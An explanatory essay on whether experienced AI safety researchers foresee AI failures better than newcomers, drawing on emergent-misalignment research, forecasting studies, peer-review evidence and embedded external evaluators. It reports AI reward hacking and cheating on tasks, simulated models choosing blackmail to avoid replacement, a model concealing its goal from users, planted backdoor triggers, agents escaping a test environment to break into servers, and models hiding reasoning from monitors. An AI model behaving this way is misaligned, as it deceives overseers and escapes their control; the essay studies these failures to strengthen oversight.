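Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest. The agents could test a method, see its score and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas for each failure. If both groups' scores had followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would still be more than two and a half standard deviations above average, and the best of four only about one.

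In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the human experts did get feedback. The 24 experts had done research directly related to their tasks, which were open-ended problems in AI development. They saw the result of each experiment before designing the next, while an AI agent did the programming. The best AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). So people's lack of feedback probably doesn't fully explain the AI's lead in Chen's study, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

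None of these studies was designed to test whether safety researchers with more years in the field predict more accurately, and most were too small to test it well. The correlation between years and accuracy would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant among ten researchers, or about 0.37 among 28. The results therefore give no reason to think that senior safety researchers predict better or worse than junior ones.

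### Theorists who predicted failures early

Some people think practical experience matters little for foreseeing AI failures, because theorists who had done hardly any machine learning predicted important ones years in advance. They often cite Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that a sufficiently advanced AI would try to protect itself and gather resources whatever its goal, because both would help it achieve that goal. They also cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five colleagues. It warned of *reward hacking*, in which an AI exploits a loophole to score well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its vision.

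Neither example fits the claim well. Omohundro had published machine learning research since the 1980s, and Amodei and his colleagues were machine learning researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Reward hacking had also occurred before the 2016 warning. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that a program meant to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, had instead built a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The warning was partly an extrapolation from failures like that one, and people who think experience improves foresight expect practitioners to be good at such extrapolation.

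In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well while weak and turn against people once it was strong enough. Theorists have also made clear mistakes. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the century.

| Prediction | Later evidence | Assessment |
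|---|---|---|
| AI will exploit loopholes in its rewards | A Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training | Right, though simpler systems had already done it |
| Advanced AI will protect itself | In simulated offices, models sometimes chose blackmail to avoid replacement | Partly right, but the testers had left them few alternatives |
| AI will hide its goals while it is weak | A model planned to mislead users about its goal, but wrote the plan down where people could read it | Partly right |
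| An ultraintelligent machine will probably exist by 2000 | None did | Wrong |

The evidence about cheating and hidden goals comes from an Anthropic experiment that the alignment researcher Owain Evans describes in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When someone asked the model about its goals, it wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people wouldn't like this, then answered that its goal was to be helpful. Bostrom had imagined an AI clever enough to conceal such a plan, but Evans thinks current models often reveal theirs.

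The warnings that came true were also vague. They didn't include dates, rates or particular systems, so "AI will exploit loopholes" would have counted as correct if an AI had done so even once in 50 years. There is also no count of the theorists' false alarms.

A vague warning can still be good advice, as the specialists' letter to OceanGate was. The warnings about reward hacking gave people a reason to look for it. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs by their AI agents and detected cheating in 2.4% of them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules. No theorist in 2016 could have predicted the 2.4% rate, but anyone who had read that year's paper could have thought to check for cheating.

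Eminent practitioners disagreed about the dangers of AI. In 2015, Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, took the danger seriously. Both had decades of experience, so experience alone can't explain their disagreement.

### A failure that surprised the field

In early 2025, a small team reported a failure that few people seem to have expected. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model learned to write such code, but it also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The team called this *emergent misalignment*. The model wrote that AI should enslave humans,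 and it suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. On a chosen set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

Before publishing, the team checked whether other researchers could have predicted its results. The team mixed the real results into a long list of possible ones and asked researchers how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the references to Hitler. Asking before publication and including other possible results avoided much of the usual hindsight bias.

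The survey is still weak evidence. Evans, who supervised the project, calls it a "little survey" in his interview with 80,000 Hours. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by another team, describes the respondents as experts, but neither account compares newcomers with veterans. Surprise is also a rough measure of prediction, because someone who correctly expected the training to have strange side effects could still be surprised that the model praised Hitler in particular.

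After the results came out, many people said they had expected them. Some alignment researchers said, more reasonably, that they had long believed training would generalise in ways nobody could foresee, and that this was one more example. But that belief would have fitted almost any odd result, so it barely counts as a prediction of this one. Anyone who had foreseen the effect should also have foreseen that it would largely disappear when users asked for the insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The belief is more useful as advice, because someone who holds it will test a model broadly after even minor training.

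A referee for *Nature* raised a more specific objection in the *Peer Review File* published with the article. Earlier research had found a single pattern inside language models that controls whether they refuse a request, so the referee thought it unsurprising that narrow training could undo refusals in general. Betley's team replied that refusing harmful requests is different from giving harmful answers to innocent ones. They had also tested models trained to stop refusing, and those models behaved quite differently.

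The team's reply is convincing. The referee had also mentioned the refusal research in an earlier report, but still called the finding "an unexpected generalisation effect". Other teams had published similar results by the second report, so the finding may have come to seem obvious. Another referee called the finding "very surprising".

Later research suggests that the effect would have been hard for anyone to predict in detail. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which the effect depended heavily on apparently minor features of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in response length. After correcting for length, the researchers could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. If something as trivial as length can change the outcome, failing to predict the effect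 reflects less badly on experts' judgment, but it is also harder for a company to know whether its own training is safe.

Developers have since missed something similar in their own models. AI companies keep "helpful-only" versions, which answer even dangerous requests, to find out what a model could do without its safeguards. According to Evans, Anthropic's staff used such models without realising that the models had themselves become somewhat malicious. The staff had as much relevant experience as anyone, and they had trained the models.

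Evans knows of no theory that predicted emergent misalignment, and his team didn't predict it either. They had trained the model on insecure code for a different project, on whether models can describe their own behaviour. When they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, it gave itself a low score. Like Klein's fire officers, they noticed that something didn't fit, and they set out to check whether the score was accurate.

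## Staffing and reviewing AI alignment work

An organisation that wanted only veterans to review its alignment research would struggle to find enough. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the staff of AI safety organisations, estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. In a field that doubles every three years, at most 31% of members can have been there for five years and 10% for ten. The researchers who scored safety proposals for Baig and colleagues had at most four years' experience.

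Many newcomers want to work on AI safety. MATS, a fellowship that pairs them with established safety researchers, had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers (MATS, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*). Each cohort has about 100 mentors, so the programme probably can't grow much without more mentors. In interviews that MATS published in 2024, safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted "amplifiers", people who can manage and support other researchers. Safety teams at the big AI companies most wanted people who could run experiments well. AI agents can now run many experiments, so those companies may now need research leads more than they did then.

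### Choosing people from their applications

MATS also checked whether anything in an application predicted how well a fellow would do. Mentors rated fellows on skill in their subject, ability to carry out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission. MATS compared these ratings with features such as education, coding test results and listed skills. For the two later cohorts, it also had reviewers' scores for publications, technical ability, motivation and independence in research.

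| Cohort | Fellows | Variation in ratings that applications explained | Variation that irrelevant features would explain by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 5–9% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% | 11–14% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 13–17% |

The last column is a rough calculation. With *n* fellows, *k* irrelevant features explain *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variation by chance, on average. MATS seems to have used three to five features for the first cohort and seven to nine for the others. By this calculation, applications had no detectable predictive value for the first cohort and only a little for the next two. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

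These look like working notes rather than a finished study. MATS concludes that applications explain less than 25% of the variation, but two of its three figures are above that. Mentors also rated only people MATS had admitted, so, as with the wartime pilots, the relationship could be much stronger among all applicants.

A test of judgment predicted which applicants mentors would want about as well as a long application did. In MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 applicants had taken a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. When one applicant whom mentors ranked for a place was compared with one whom they didn't, the ranked applicant had the higher test score 63% of the time, and the higher composite score for research, technical and soft skills 62% of the time. The two scores were almost unrelated, so combining them might raise the figure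 to about 68%. But these figures measure how well the scores predicted whom mentors wanted, not who did good research, and mentors may have seen the test scores.

MATS flagged 24 of these applicants for misusing AI tools. On average, they scored as high as the top group. An organisation that wants to test its reviewers now has to make sure the reviewers answer the questions themselves.

### Who writes good reviews

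Medical journals have studied whether senior people review better. In 1993, Arthur Evans and colleagues examined 226 reviewers for the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. Reviewers had an 87% chance of producing a good review if they were under 40, worked at a top institution, were well known to the editor and didn't know who had written the paper, compared with 7% for those with none of these characteristics. Reviewers of higher academic rank did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

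Nick Black and colleagues found weaker patterns at the *BMJ* in 1998. The reviewer characteristics they recorded explained only 8% of the variation in quality across 690 reviews. Training in epidemiology or statistics was the only characteristic linked to higher ratings from both editors and authors. Editors also rated younger reviewers higher. Reviews improved with the time spent on them, up to about three hours.

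Younger reviewers might have more time, or come from a better-trained generation. In a 2011 study, Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch avoided the second problem by following the same people over time. Over 14 years, editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* had rated nearly 15,000 reviews by about 1,500 reviewers. The ratings of 92% of reviewers fell, but only by about 0.04 points a year on a five-point scale. Reviewers may have grown bored or busy, or editors may have become harder to please, but it seems unlikely that reviewing improved with practice.

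In machine learning, the field closest to alignment, Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues tried recruiting novices to review papers for ICML 2020, a major conference. They asked 134 junior researchers, mostly students, to write a trial review, then chose 52 and guided them through the process. Senior members of the programme committee said that 30% of the novices' reviews exceeded expectations, compared with 14% of the ordinary reviewers' reviews. The novices had passed a test that the others hadn't, so the result is weak evidence about novices in general, but it shows that a short trial can find good reviewers whom a conference would normally overlook.

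All four studies measured what editors or senior colleagues thought of a review, but a thorough, polite review can still miss a fatal flaw. In a 2008 experiment at the *BMJ*, researchers inserted nine major errors into a paper, and the 607 reviewers who read it found fewer than three on average. A company that adopts the novice scheme should therefore plant errors in the trial document and count how many each candidate finds.

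### A panel of two

Suppose a company asks two people to estimate how much a new training method will reduce deception in a model, and averages their answers. If their errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ, the variance of the average's error is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4

Suppose each senior researcher's estimate has an error variance of 1, and seniors' errors have a correlation of 0.6 because they trained on the same problems. The average of two seniors' estimates has an error variance of (1 + 1 + 1.2)/4 = 0.80. An outsider is less accurate, with a variance of 1.3, but the outsider's errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the seniors'. Averaging one senior's estimate with the outsider's gives a lower variance of (1 + 1.3 + 0.2 × √1.3)/4, or about 0.63.

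| Panel | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|
| One senior | 1.00 |
| Two seniors | 0.80 |
| Three seniors | 0.73 |
| One senior and the outsider | 0.63 |
| Two seniors and the outsider | 0.55 |

Adding the outsider, though a weaker judge, improves the panel more than adding a second senior would, and one senior with the outsider does better than three seniors. The outsider would remain the better choice until their variance reached about 1.9.

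The result is more sensitive to the correlation. If the outsider's errors correlated with the senior's at 0.4 instead of 0.1, the company would do slightly better with a second senior. The correlation could easily reach 0.4 if the outsider did a fellowship under the senior and reads the same blogs. Nobody seems to have measured these correlations among alignment researchers, but a company could estimate them from its staff's past predictions.

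### Practices and the evidence for them

The grades in this table are for alignment work specifically, so good evidence from another field counts for less.

| Practice | Best evidence | Main gap | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record predictions before experiments and score them | Short tests and past scores identified good forecasters better than credentials did | Few of the forecasts were about safety measures failing | Moderate |
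| Collect views before discussion | People who saw a plausible list underestimated what it left out | Few direct comparisons with open discussion | Moderate |
| Mix backgrounds | Unrelated errors cancel out, and mathematics unfamiliar to most cryptographers broke SIKE | Nobody knows how far alignment researchers' errors overlap | Weak to moderate |
| Give juniors a protected route for warnings | McLure's reports of bent steel at Quebec | Accident records leave out junior staff's false alarms | Weak |
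| Use seniors where they have relevant practice | Specialists in telephone systems found the most flaws in a telephone service | Says little about extra years, or about parts that are new to everyone | Fairly strong for familiar parts |

A weak evidence grade is no reason to reject a practice that takes little time. Writing down a probability takes a minute, and asking people for their views by email before a meeting takes not much more. Mixing backgrounds takes longer, because an outsider has to learn the system and some of their questions will waste the insiders' time.

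Seniority would be a poor way to apply the last practice. Someone who has run training for ten years has experience spotting broken training runs, but perhaps none guessing how a model would evade a monitor. A company might get better guesses from a junior researcher who has spent two years attacking monitors.

### Predictions worth scoring

Companies usually rely on several safety measures at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit depends on whether the measures fail together. If ten measures each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion when their failures are independent, but 10% when they always fail together.

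Dung and Mai assess seven alignment techniques against seven general failure modes, such as a sudden jump in AI capability that defeats a technique which worked on weaker models. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical, but researchers could test some of its 49 judgments about whether a particular failure mode would defeat a particular technique.

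For example, one of the seven techniques trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and another uses ratings from an AI model. Each researcher could state the probability that a flaw which survives the first technique will also survive the second. The company could then plant flaws in small models and measure how often this happens. In a 2024 experiment that Dung and Mai cite, Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted a flaw by giving a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and three standard training techniques together failed to remove it.

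The *Brier score*, a common way to score such predictions, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A researcher who gives the flaw an 80% chance of surviving scores 0.04 if it survives and 0.64 if it doesn't, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. The more confident researcher therefore does a little better than the other when right and much worse when wrong.

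The company would need a long time to tell two researchers apart by their scores. If one is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, it would need about 350 predictions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Groups are easier to compare. If 20 senior and 20 junior researchers made 20 predictions each, the company would have 400 predictions per group, though these would provide less evidence if everyone was wrong about the same experiments.

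### Outsiders inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders could not have caught this by testing a finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

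Anthropic moved in that direction in October, when it announced employee-like access for a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff got company laptops, office space and roughly the tools Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories.

In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic on an important point in the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Nobody can yet say who was right, but a company learns more from a reviewer who sometimes disagrees with it than from one who never does.

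The public has to take much of METR's work on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. When a committee of British MPs asked for the full version, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

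Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In the panel example, such ties could raise the outsider's correlation towards 0.4. But the people best able to judge frontier models have mostly worked with or near the people who build them, and someone unfamiliar with the field might have a variance far above 1.9.

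OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, whom it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
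|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six staff for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
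| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture problems such as deception | Six weeks, unpaid, and no publishing of results on internal-only models |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable, although OpenAI's board safety committee will receive Transluce's complete findings. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

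In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

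Von Arx's point matters for anyone who wants outsiders on a panel. At Morton Thiokol, the people who feared that Challenger's seals would fail had handled damaged seals from earlier flights. An assessor who sees only documents a company has selected could be clever and independent and still lack that kind of knowledge.

OpenAI wants alignment work to support safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

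Such a case might contain the four claims Apollo will examine: that training gave models no incentive to subvert control, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that no subversion has occurred inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 66%.

The claims probably aren't independent. A model that recognised tests and hid its reasoning could make the last three look true when they were false. This is a real concern, since Apollo Research reports that models' awareness of evaluation affected their behaviour in its earlier work with OpenAI. A reviewer of a safety case should therefore look for single flaws that would defeat several claims. OpenAI's researchers could also write down a probability for each claim before Apollo publishes its findings, which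 would give them some of the feedback their field lacks.

### Whether people speak up

A good prediction helps only if the person who makes it speaks up. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

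The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

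OpenAI gave no more detail about what the three had done, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The effect on colleagues depends on what they believe happened. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, a junior researcher who isn't sure what is allowed may decide to say nothing to an assessor.

Suppose ten people notice a flaw and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. Someone will report it 97% of the time. If fear lowers each person's chance to 5%, someone will report it only 40% of the time. If only two people notice the flaw, the same fear lowers the chance that anyone reports it from 51% to about 10%. With a new technology, it may often be the case that only a couple of people notice a flaw, since few will have the unusual knowledge needed to foresee how it fails.

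Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. An AI company could let any employee contact an embedded assessor on similar terms. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is stricter. According to NPR, if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI has secrets to protect, but this rule will deter employees who don't want their managers to know they are worried.

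### What senior people are still for

A company that replaced its senior reviewers with talented juniors might get better warnings but act on fewer of them. Someone has to be able to halt an expensive training run on incomplete evidence when a rival is only a few weeks behind, and a first-year fellow can't do that, however good their forecasts. The Thiokol engineers were right but had no vote in the decision, and at Quebec the contractor's chief engineer ignored even Theodore Cooper's telegram.

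Senior people can also answer for a decision afterwards. A named research lead has a reputation to lose, while a panel of forecasters can spread the blame so widely that nobody feels responsible for checking. But a reputation doesn't guarantee that someone will check. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer on the Quebec Bridge, had a great one and still never visited the site while the superstructure was going up.

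Some of what experienced researchers know isn't written down. Researchers rarely publish failed experiments, so a lead who has been at a company for six years may be the only person who remembers that a team tried a similar safety measure and dropped it. Exciting new results often turn out to be caused by bugs, and researchers learn to recognise the common ones by being fooled by them. None of the studies of alignment researchers tested this kind of knowledge, which would help little in judging an unfamiliar proposal in a few minutes.

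Mentoring may be the strongest reason to value experienced researchers. The heart surgeons in Massachusetts improved after colleagues' failures at their own hospital, but not after failures elsewhere, which suggests that people learn much from working near someone whose mistakes they can see. A field that doubles every three years needs many such people. Routine reviews take up time that research leads could spend with newcomers, so it may make sense to give more first reviews to juniors who have passed a trial, and to have seniors go over the results with them.

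The authority that makes senior people useful also lets them suppress a warning, as Cooper did when he blocked a second check of his drawings. A company could let a research lead stop work alone, but require a second person from outside the lead's team to agree before anyone dismisses a written warning.
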